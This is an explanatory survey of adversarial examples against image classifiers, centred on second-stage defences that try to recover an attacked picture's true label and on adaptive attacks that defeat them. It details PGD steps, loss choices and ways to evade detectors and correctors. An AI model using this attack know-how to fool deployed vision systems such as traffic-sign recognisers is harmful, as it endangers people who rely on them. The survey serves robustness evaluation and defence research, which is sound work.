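# Adaptive attacks on defences that recover the true label of an adversarial example in a second stage

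## What is a second-stage defence, and what does it mean to attack one adaptively?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Most defences aim to make the classifier harder to fool. The designer of a second-stage defence assumes that some attacks will still succeed, and adds a second component after the classifier to estimate the label the picture had before it was altered. This component uses the classifier's scores, the way those scores change when the picture is altered again, or a repaired copy of the picture. An adaptive attacker takes both components into account when designing the altered picture,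 so that the corrected label is also wrong.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is its true label and $f$ is the classifier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the usual definition in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where a picture $x'$ is an adversarial example if the distance $\|x'-x\|$ is small and $f(x') \neq y$. Such an attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ beforehand and needs $f(x') = t$. A defence that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, so people who propose defences usually test them against untargeted attacks.

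The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, defines how small the change to a picture must be. Researchers most often measure the change with the maximum-change norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a change of up to eight steps on the original scale, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. However, the attacker may change every value in the picture at once. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker has 3,072 values to adjust.

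The 8/255 budget is customary for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and 98 of them are in the CIFAR-10 track with that budget. The leaderboard uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

A limit on pixel changes is a crude model of what real attackers do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call it "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they argue that a precise limit makes a robustness claim falsifiable, and that a system that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a defence that holds when pixel changes are limited to 8/255 may still fail against a rotated picture or a sticker.

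### Logits, losses and projected gradient descent

For an input $x$, a classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit and written $z(x)_i$ for class $i$. It returns the class with the highest logit as the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

An attacker needs a single number that rises as the classifier's output gets worse. That number is the loss, and two versions recur throughout the literature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set them side by side:

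$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Cross-entropy grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. The margin loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the true class, so it is positive exactly when another class has a higher logit than the true one. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for lorry. The cross-entropy is about 0.14 and the margin is −2. If a perturbation changes the logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the cross-entropy rises to about 1.0, the margin rises to +0.5, and the predicted label changes to dog.

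The standard way to raise the loss within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the basic test of robustness. For the maximum-change norm, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k} L(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ steps, and $x_0$ is usually a random point within the budget. $L$ is the loss, and its gradient, $\nabla_{x_k} L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. $B$ is the set of all pictures within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns the result to that set. With the maximum-change norm, the projection clips each value.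 For example, if the original value is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 8, an update that would take the value to 109 stops at 108. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. After tens or hundreds of steps, the attacker submits the final picture.

AutoAttack, the standard automated test suite, comes from the same paper by Croce and Hein. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Croce and Hein presented it as the minimal test for any new defence and said explicitly that it is not the ultimate attack.

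The result of such tests is the robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried on each picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. If one attack fools the system on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the robust accuracy is zero, although it would be 50 per cent under either attack alone. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey labels 93.6 per cent of untouched pictures correctly and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255. It has no second stage, and its robustness comes from adversarial training, in which developers put adversarial examples into the training data.

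### Rejecting a picture or recovering its label

In a second-stage defence, $f$ is only the first part of the system. Call it the base classifier. The second stage, $g$, takes the base classifier's outputs, and sometimes the picture too, and returns a corrected label. The two together form the defended system, whose final label is

$$G(x) = g(z(x), x)$$

Designs for $g$ differ widely. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recover the original logits from those of attacked pictures. Other designers run $f$ again on altered copies of the picture, and these extra runs count as part of $g$.

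The user receives only $G(x)$, so the attacker wins when $G(x') \neq y$. Fooling the base classifier is not enough, since $g$ may restore the correct label. The attacker can also win without fooling the base classifier, if $g$ changes a correct $f(x')$ to a wrong label.

Recovering the true label is more ambitious than detection. A detector only flags suspicious inputs, which the system then discards. This is enough for many uses, such as a login system that refuses a suspicious face. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use a tampered stop sign to show when detection is not enough. If a self-driving car detects the tampering and discards the image, it has no stop sign to obey and drives through the junction. Stopping at every suspicious sign is also dangerous, because the sign might have been a speed limit on a fast road. The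 car needs to recover the sign's true label, a task they call rectification.

Altered road signs can fool research models. Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a road-sign classifier output a chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle. Cars on sale have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and vehicle. Twenty-eight had no effect, although some functions failed every time. One likely reason is that many of these cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attack meant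 to hide the sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. The stop-sign attack is therefore a good reason to want a defence that recovers the true label, but it is a poor estimate of the present danger on the road.

### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

PGD needs gradients, and gradients require access to the network's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none but can perhaps submit pictures and read the outputs, and gray-box if they are anywhere in between. These terms become ambiguous when a system has two components, because an attacker may know everything about $f$ and nothing about $g$. For example, the "grey-box" attacker in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) has full knowledge of the classifier and none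 of the defence.

An oblivious attack ignores the second stage. The attacker runs PGD or a similar attack against $f$ alone, and the evaluator then checks $G$'s output on the result. In an adaptive attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define it, the attacker designs the attack after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and budget.

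A defence can stop nearly every attack that ignores it and still fail completely against an adaptive one. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, one of which was a separate network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it caught 98 per cent of the adversarial examples they had made against the classifier alone. They then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran the same attack algorithm on that. Every attack now fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, and the average perturbation grew only slightly, from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean distance.

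Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the system works, even if real attackers seldom do, because nobody can count on keeping a design secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples, but allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each picture qualifies, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, since an attacker could find it by subtraction. The principle also matters because calling a defence robust within a budget means claiming that no picture within the budget defeats it, and a test against someone who was not trying to defeat it is very weak evidence for that claim.

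Oblivious tests, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, are useful only for eliminating defences that fail even then. Carlini and Wagner included them in 2017 for that purpose. They later regretted not saying so, because other researchers had cited their paper to justify using only oblivious tests.

The word "adaptive" describes what the attacker knows, so an adaptive attack can still be a bad one. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had already been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks, but better-designed attacks broke all thirteen.

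Second-stage defences are especially exposed to this problem because ordinary attacks leave traces that a second stage can exploit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that PGD tends to produce pictures on which the classifier is abnormally confident, while attacks that seek the smallest change leave the picture abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. Morimoto and colleagues rely on closeness to the boundary. They push the attacked picture onward until its label changes, and take the new label as the true one. In their main experiment, on three image collections and seven standard attacks, this recovered the right label for between 91 and 100 per cent of the pictures that had fooled the classifier. All seven attacks were aimed at $f$. An attacker who knew about the extra push would have no reason to leave the picture where one push restores the right label.

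The oblivious attacker searches $B$ for a picture that maximises the loss of $f$, while the adaptive attacker searches the same set for any picture with $G(x') \neq y$. Recovery measured against the oblivious attacker is an upper bound on recovery against the adaptive one, because an attacker who knows $g$ can always submit the oblivious attacker's picture. It gives no lower bound, and for the MNIST detector the reported 98 per cent fell to zero under adaptive attack.

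## How does a second stage recover the true label?

The designs below all exploit the traces that oblivious attacks leave. Most date from 2019 to 2022, but Morimoto and colleagues published a re-attacking method of the same kind in 2026.

### What an ordinary attack leaves behind

PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, many of them after the label has already changed. These extra steps keep increasing the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the logits is $p_i$ for each wrong class $i$ and $p_y - 1$ for the true class $y$. In the previous section, the cat picture's logits had become 3.5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for lorry. The probabilities are 0.37, 0.60 and 0.03, so the gradient is −0.63 for cat, +0.60 for dog and +0.03 for lorry. Further steps therefore raise the dog logit and lower the cat logit, and the dog logit can end up higher than it would be for an ordinary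 picture of a dog. The other logits shift too, because every logit depends on the same pixels.

An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops as soon as the dog logit passes the cat logit, so cat is a close second and returning the runner-up would often restore the right label. According to Morimoto and colleagues, this reasoning holds only when the picture lies very close to the boundary and no third class has a significant logit, so that the problem is effectively a choice between two classes. An irregular boundary also weakens the argument.

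A defender can also add noise to the picture and measure how the logits shift, or train extra classes for attacked pictures and map those classes back to the real ones. This section covers methods that use other signals, starting with the logits themselves.

### Correcting the logits

*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes and three ready-made classifiers. It first runs PGD on all 50,000 validation images and finds that the attack usually raises the average of the 1,000 logits. A shift in the average suggests that an image has been attacked but doesn't reveal its true label, so the paper trains a network to recover the label.

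They attacked each of the roughly 1.3 million training pictures with PGD, using a budget of 16/255, ten steps and a step size of 2/255. They recorded the base classifier's logits for the clean and attacked versions, and trained $g$ to output the true label from either. Each training example was clean with probability 0.3 and attacked otherwise. The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 units:

$$g(z) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

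Here $z$ holds the 1,000 logits, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. The two matrices together contain about 20 million weights. The function $g$ takes only the logits as input, not the picture, and the defended system returns the class with the highest entry in $g(z(x))$.

Most of the comparisons used 1,000 pictures, one per class, that the ResNet-50 classifier labelled correctly before the attack. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy on these to zero, and the corrector restored the right label for 75.4 per cent. A corrector with a single layer restored only 41.9 per cent, so a weighted sum of the logits is not enough. When the corrector was applied to clean pictures, 96.5 per cent kept their correct label.

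On the full validation set, DenseNet-121, another of the classifiers, labels 74.47 per cent of clean pictures correctly. Oddly, the figure rises to 88.29 per cent after PGD and correction. The attack probably supplies the extra information, because an untargeted PGD attacker uses the true label to compute every gradient. The way the logits move therefore depends on that label, even when the classifier mislabelled the clean picture. The researchers compare this to "label leaking", in which an adversarially trained model scores higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

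ResNet-50 seems to show the same effect. It correctly labels 76.13 per cent of the full set of clean pictures, and the corrected accuracy under PGD is 72.39 per cent. If the corrector restores about 75.4 per cent of the pictures that ResNet-50 originally had right, those contribute only 57 percentage points of the corrected accuracy, and the other 15 must come from pictures that ResNet-50 had mislabelled before the attack. Some of the measured recovery is therefore a by-product of how the researchers ran the attack, and an attacker who pushed away from the classifier's own prediction could remove that gain.

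The corrector's accuracy also depends heavily on which attack the defender trained it on. The researchers tried three more attacks. MIM is similar to PGD but adds momentum and drops the random start. DeepFool takes the shortest path over the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) minimises the size of the change together with a margin loss. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 pictures that each corrector labelled correctly after each attack.

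| Corrector trained on | PGD | MIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| C&W | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

An attacker who knew only that the defender had trained on PGD could cut the accuracy from 75.4 to 10.3 per cent by switching to C&W, without computing any gradients through $g$.

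To find out why transfer is so uneven, the researchers measured how much each input logit $z_k$ influences the corrected score of the true class $i$, compared with its average influence on all the classes:

$$S_k = \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_k} - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{l=1}^{C} \frac{\partial g_l}{\partial z_k}$$

$C$ is the number of classes. A large $S_k$ means that raising the logit of class $k$ favours the true class over the rest. The researchers picked the ten classes that most often had a large $S_k$ and called them supporting classes. For correctors trained on PGD, these are largely the same few classes whatever the image contains, most prominently "manhole cover". For correctors trained on DeepFool, the most influential class is always the image's true class, which fits the fact that DeepFool leaves the true class a close second. These correctors thus learn to promote a strong runner-up,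 which PGD examples lack.

An attacker might also defeat the corrector by lowering the logits of the supporting classes. When the researchers subtracted 20 from these logits and fed the result to $g$, correction almost always failed, and the label very likely stayed at the wrong class. However, they edited the logits by hand, and a real attacker would have to produce such logits by changing pixels within the budget.

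All four attacks in the paper target the base classifier $f$ alone, and none runs through the correction network $g$. The researchers leave open whether an attack exists that their corrector cannot undo. Testing an attack on both networks is technically possible, since $g$ is an ordinary network and PGD can follow the gradient through $g$ and $f$ together. The 75.4 per cent was measured against an oblivious attacker whose method the defender knew in advance.

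### Predicting the original class from past label changes

Even the wrong label alone carries some information, because untargeted attacks favour certain substitutions. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much. They attacked a set of pictures and recorded which label each one had before and after. For a new picture with the wrong label $j$, they then scored each possible original class $k$:

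$$p_j^k = \frac{\frac{1}{D} + \sum_{x \in S_j} p(k \mid x)}{1 + |S_j|}$$

$S_j$ is the set of recorded pictures whose label changed to $j$, $D$ is the number of classes, and $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gave class $k$ before the attack. The guess is the class with the highest score. On MNIST, against a one-step version of PGD, the guess matched the original prediction for 40.15 per cent of pictures, compared with 11.11 per cent for a random choice among the nine other digits. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, it matched for 16.3 per cent of pictures with ResNet-50.

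The method works because an untargeted attack tends to change the label to a class that was already plausible. On Places365 with ResNet-50, the classifier had ranked the new label second for the clean picture in 41.1 per cent of cases, and for DeepFool the share was 65.79 per cent. An attacker can remove this pattern by choosing the wrong label at random. When Li and colleagues did this, the share fell to 0.31 per cent, close to the 0.27 per cent expected from guessing.

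On Places365, replacing every predicted label with the retrieved class would lower accuracy after the one-step attack. ResNet-50 still gave the true label to 16.72 per cent of the attacked pictures, while the retrieved class was correct for only 12.52 per cent. The method is more useful for measuring how much an attack reveals about the true label than as a defence.

### Reading the intermediate layers

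A neural network processes a picture in successive layers, and an ordinary attack targets only the output of the last one. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier layers often retain evidence of the original class. Its geometric argument shows only that a picture can cross the final boundary while staying on the right side of the boundaries at earlier layers, not how often this happens.

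*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) later provided experimental support. It found that the probability of the attacker's chosen class rises only in the very last layers, and that an attack designed for the middle layers fools those layers but leaves the early and late ones largely unaffected. The evidence for the true label survives in the earlier layers because the attacker did not target them, but an adaptive attacker can target several groups of layers at once.

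FACM attaches a small classifier to each intermediate layer and combines its scores with those of the base classifier to make a corrector. A second set of correctors rebuilds the picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and then runs the base classifier on the result. Another small network assigns each corrector a probability. FACM draws a few correctors at random according to those probabilities (three in the CIFAR-10 experiments) and averages their outputs.

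Yang and colleagues tested FACM against attackers who knew about its correctors and attackers who did not. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 3.96 per cent. With FACM, accuracy was 77.61 per cent when the attacker was unaware of the defence and 13.41 per cent when the attacker knew the whole system. An informed PGD attacker reduced accuracy to 0.61 per cent with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size.

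Even these informed attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. On MNIST, the system kept 75.39 per cent accuracy under the C&W attack when the attacker knew about FACM, but only 61.37 per cent when the attacker did not. An informed attacker can always submit the oblivious attacker's pictures, so the informed attack must have been badly tuned or hampered by the random choice of correctors. The system's true accuracy against an informed attacker is therefore lower than the paper reports.

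More recent work on layers has moved towards detection. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that uses inconsistencies between layers to flag suspicious pictures, but does not return a corrected label.

### Asking a generative model which class fits

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that produces artificial pictures and a discriminator that scores how likely a picture is to be real. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a version whose discriminator also gives a probability for each class, $p_D(c \mid x)$. If a picture looks unreal, or looks unlike the class that the base classifier chose, their detector flags it. The corrected label is then

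$$\arg\max_{c \neq f(x)} p_D(c \mid x)$$

which is the discriminator's favourite class after the base classifier's answer has been struck out. On CIFAR-10 this restored the right label for 84.23 per cent of the pictures they had detected from a high-confidence C&W attack, and 83.16 per cent from a low-confidence one. Keeping the base classifier's answer among the candidates lowered these figures by less than two points, so nearly all the work comes from having a second classifier that the attacker did not aim at. A variant that generates pictures by a different method, pix2pix, reached 86 to 88 per cent.

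These percentages leave out every attacked picture that escaped the detector. If the detector misses a picture that has fooled the base classifier, the user gets the wrong label. If it flags a picture that the base classifier has labelled correctly, the correction rule excludes that label, so the final label is certain to be wrong. An attacker could therefore succeed by triggering the detector without fooling the base classifier. Ordinary false alarms have the same effect. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues set the detector to flag 14 per cent of clean pictures, and at that setting the rule would mislabel all the correctly classified pictures among them.

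The attacker in that test knew the full defence but tried only to fool the base classifier and escape the detector, and never optimised against the corrected label. With no limit on the size of the change, every picture received the attacker's chosen label without raising an alarm. The results with a fixed limit on the change are harder to trust, because the published objective minimises the discriminator's scores, although the detector raises an alarm when those scores are low. Either the formula contains a sign error or the attack optimised in the wrong direction.

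### Planting traps for the attacker to follow

The other designers take the attack as it comes and study its traces. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, arranged for attacks to leave a trace that they had chosen beforehand. They assigned each class a hidden watermark, a pattern of pixel values, and built a decoder $W$ that measures how well a picture matches each one. They then added the decoder's scores to those of the original classifier $C$:

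$$M(x) = \frac{C(x) + W(x)}{|C(x) + W(x)|}$$

The combined model $M$ is the base classifier that the attacker faces. On clean pictures the decoder's scores are small compared with the classifier's, so the label rarely changes. But the decoder's gradients are much larger, because the match depends on where each pixel value falls within a repeating interval. In the finer of the two patterns, a change of three steps on the 0-to-255 scale turns a perfect match into a complete mismatch. An attacker who follows the gradient to lower the score for "cat" will therefore mostly destroy the match with the cat watermark. The planted points towards which the gradient leads are the "attractors" of the title.

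The analyser flags a picture if any watermark score is unusually high or low, or if the scores vary too much. If the pattern indicates an untargeted attack, it returns the class with the lowest watermark score, which is probably the one the attacker pushed down. If the pattern indicates a targeted attack, it returns the label from $C$ alone.

Against oblivious attackers on CIFAR-10, label recovery varied widely by attack. PGD fooled the combined model on 94.6 per cent of pictures, and the analyser flagged all of these and recovered every label. JSMA, a targeted attack that changes only a few pixels, fooled the model every time. The analyser flagged 92.9 per cent of the JSMA pictures but recovered the true label for only 10.9 per cent of those it flagged. Zhang and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 7.1 per cent for JSMA because they count a flagged picture as a failed attack,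 but the analyser recovered the true label for only about 10 per cent of all JSMA pictures.

They also gave the attacker access to the label that the analyser returns and reran all eighteen attacks against it. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on 6.3 per cent of pictures, DeepFool on 3.3 per cent, and the most successful attack, which applies a single perturbation to many pictures, on 28.1 per cent. That last figure conflicts with the oblivious results unless flagged pictures again count as failed attacks. In the oblivious test, the same type of attack left about 78 per cent of pictures with a wrong final label, including failed recoveries, and an informed attacker could have submitted those same pictures.

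Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against the defence. The Sign-OPT attack uses only the final label to search for the smallest change that makes that label wrong. When it had access to the detection and recovery results, it still found an adversarial example for every picture, and the average change on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.102 without the defence to 0.251 with it. If those figures are Euclidean distances on the 0-to-1 scale, as is usual for Sign-OPT, then a change of 0.251 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values alters each by little more than 1/255.

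Zhang and colleagues also excluded the most obvious adaptive attack from their tests. The attacker could compute gradients through $M$ but could not take it apart, and they concede that anyone who extracted $C$ could break the defence. To prevent extraction, they trained a version in which the classifier and decoder share layers. An attacker can avoid the attractors in that version by training a substitute model on similar data, attacking the substitute and submitting the resulting pictures. PGD pictures made this way fooled the shared-layer model 59 per cent of the time and an undefended model 62.9 per cent of the time.

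No outside team appears to have re-tested the recovered label. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) reuses attractors to give each buyer's copy of a model different weaknesses. The nearest outside evidence concerns trapdoors, a defence from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). A trapdoor is a fixed perturbation that the defender trains the model to misclassify, so that attacks drift towards it and a detector can recognise them. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini used an early copy of the code to cut the basic version's detection rate to zero within the original limits on the perturbation. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* acknowledges that two of Carlini's attacks break the basic version, and its designers responded by adding randomness and more layers. The break does not automatically apply to attractors,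 because they vary from picture to picture while a trapdoor is the same for all. However, both defences depend on the attacker following a gradient that the defender has shaped.

The table lists the five methods. Their percentages come from different datasets, attacks and definitions of success, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Source | Signal | Recovery rule | Result against oblivious attacks | Could the attacker optimise against the recovered label? |
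|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* | All the logits | A two-layer network outputs corrected logits | 75.4% recovered (PGD, ImageNet) | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | The wrong label alone | Most likely original class in a record of past changes | 40.15% matched on MNIST, 16.3% on Places365 (one-step attack) | Not tested; random target labels cut the match rate to 0.31% on Places365 |
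| Yang and colleagues | Outputs of intermediate layers | Average of randomly drawn correctors | 77.61% accuracy (DeepFool, CIFAR-10) | Yes; accuracy fell to 13.41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Class probabilities from a GAN's discriminator | Most probable class other than the base classifier's | 83–84% of detected pictures recovered (C&W, CIFAR-10) | No; the attack targeted the classifier and detector |
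| Zhang and colleagues | Match with hidden watermarks | Worst-matching class, or the original classifier's label if the attack looks targeted | 100% of detected pictures recovered for PGD, 10.9% for JSMA (CIFAR-10) | Yes, but without taking the model apart; PGD succeeded on 6.3%, Sign-OPT on all with no size limit |

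## What should the attacker optimise?

Most of the attacks in the previous section increased the loss of the base classifier $f$, but whether an attack succeeds depends only on the final label $G(x')$. An attacker who knows the second stage $g$ can try to change that label directly, but PGD cannot optimise a yes-or-no outcome. It needs a loss that changes gradually with the pixels, and a badly chosen loss can move the input away from those that would fool the defence.

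### Four outcomes, two of them successes

On an attacked picture, the base classifier may be right or wrong, and so may the final label. An invented system with three classes shows all four combinations. Class 1 is the true class. To catch overconfident PGD pictures, the second stage returns the runner-up if the top logit exceeds 10, and otherwise returns the top class. (Real defences have used similar rules: *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes one that relabels a picture when its logits shift past a threshold under added noise.)

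| Logits | Base label | Final label | Base cross-entropy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 1), clean picture | 1, right | 1, right | 0.05 | None |
| (4, 14, 1) | 2, wrong | 1, right | 10.00 | Fails |
| (4, 7, 1) | 2, wrong | 2, wrong | 3.05 | Succeeds |
| (11, 3, 1) | 1, right | 2, wrong | 0.0004 | Succeeds |

In the last row, the attacker makes the base classifier more confident in the correct answer. This triggers the correction rule, which replaces the correct answer with the runner-up.

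A second stage can change correct labels to wrong ones even without an attacker. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, the C&W-trained network changed the label of 17.2 per cent of the clean images that the base classifier got right, far more than the PGD-trained version did.

There is also evidence that attackers can exploit this. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested AID-purifier, which adjusts each picture so that a network trained to detect attacks is less likely to flag it, and then classifies the result. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, the base classifier kept 49.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. With the purifier added, a direct attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 43.8 per cent. For at least 5.5 per cent of the pictures, the attacker could fool the defended system although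 AutoAttack had found no way to fool the base classifier. Unless AutoAttack missed a way to do so, the base classifier was right about the attacked versions of those pictures and the purifier caused the error.

An evaluator can miss such cases by discarding every perturbation that fails against the base classifier. AutoAttack does this by default, returning the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. Croce and colleagues found this problem in SODEF, a defence that inserts a layer defined by a differential equation before the classifier's final layers. On pictures that AutoAttack had produced against the base classifier, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9 per cent, against 53.9 per cent for the base classifier alone. They then used a version of PGD that raised the loss on every picture and kept the result even if the base label was still right. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent,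 below the base classifier's. Some of the fall may have another cause, since AutoAttack also stops perturbing a picture once it is misclassified, and a barely misclassified picture is easier to correct.

### Why the base loss is a poor guide

In the invented example, an attacker who chose the attacked picture with the highest base cross-entropy would submit (4, 14, 1), the only one of the three that fails. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch between loss and success in a defence with extra classes.

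PGD on the base loss could even reach a successful adversarial example and then move past it. As the class 2 logit rises, the logits might reach (4, 7, 1), where the final label is wrong, and then (4, 14, 1), where it is right again. The attacker could keep the successful example by checking the final label after every step. That check would not help find (11, 3, 1), because the base loss falls as the class 1 logit rises.

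An obvious repair is to add a bonus $w$ whenever the final label is wrong:

$$L_w(x') = L_{\text{base}}(x') + w \cdot \mathbf{1}[G(x') \neq y]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The failure still scores 10.00, while the successes (4, 7, 1) and (11, 3, 1) score $3.05 + w$ and $0.0004 + w$. With a bonus of $w = 7$, (4, 7, 1) scores 10.05, which is above the failure, but (11, 3, 1) scores 7.00, which is below it. Both successes rank above the failure only if $w$ is about 10 or more.

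Even that is enough only for these logits. The second stage would also correct (4, 24, 1), which has a base loss of 20, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is safe for every picture. The attacker can solve this by capping the base loss at 1, replacing $L_{\text{base}}$ with $\min(L_{\text{base}}, 1)$. The failure now scores 1 and the successes score $1 + w$ and $0.0004 + w$, so a $w$ just above 1 is enough. The same $w$ works for all logits, because the capped loss always lies between 0 and 1.

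The capped loss with its bonus works well for choosing among finished images but poorly for finding them. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes the final label, so the bonus has zero gradient almost everywhere. At (4, 14, 1) the capped base loss is flat too, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The attacker needs a loss that also measures how close the final label is to changing.

### Consistent losses

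Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, which for a second-stage defence means a stronger attack on the final label. Consistency is separate from how hard a loss is to optimise. If a loss is inconsistent, even the image with the highest loss within the perturbation budget may fail to fool the defence.

In one of their thirteen case studies, a sensible-looking loss has this flaw. The defence has one detector per class, each trained to give a high score $h_i(x)$ to genuine pictures of its class and a low score to attacked pictures from other classes. In one version, the system returns the class with the highest score and rejects the picture if that score is too low. The defence's designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes, $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$. An attacker could increase this loss indefinitely without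 changing the label by raising all the scores equally.

Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class $t$ and raised the difference between its score and the highest score of any other class. Once $t$ was ahead, they kept raising its score to avoid rejection. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5 per cent of clean pictures, robust accuracy fell from the reported 55 per cent to 37 per cent. Trying every target class also strengthens an attack, so the better loss may not account for the whole drop.

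An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences, takes a majority vote among three networks that run at different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the cross-entropy of the networks' average probabilities, although they knew this loss was inconsistent. Suppose there are two classes and the networks give the true class probabilities of 0.01, 0.55 and 0.55. The average is 0.37 and the loss is 0.99, but the networks vote two to one for the true class. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, they vote for the wrong class, but the loss is only 0.46. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5 per cent at a budget of about 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no need to build a better one.

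A consistent loss matters most when an attack fails. A picture that makes $G$ return the wrong label is a valid adversarial example whatever loss produced it. But if an attack with an inconsistent loss finds nothing, the defence may be robust or the loss may have steered the attack towards the wrong pictures, and the robust accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

### Attack the full defence first

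Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence. If the defence is differentiable end to end, the attack should go through all of it, including any preprocessing of the image. The attacker should add further loss terms only if the simple attack fails. A simple attack that fails is also easier to diagnose, because fewer parts could be at fault.

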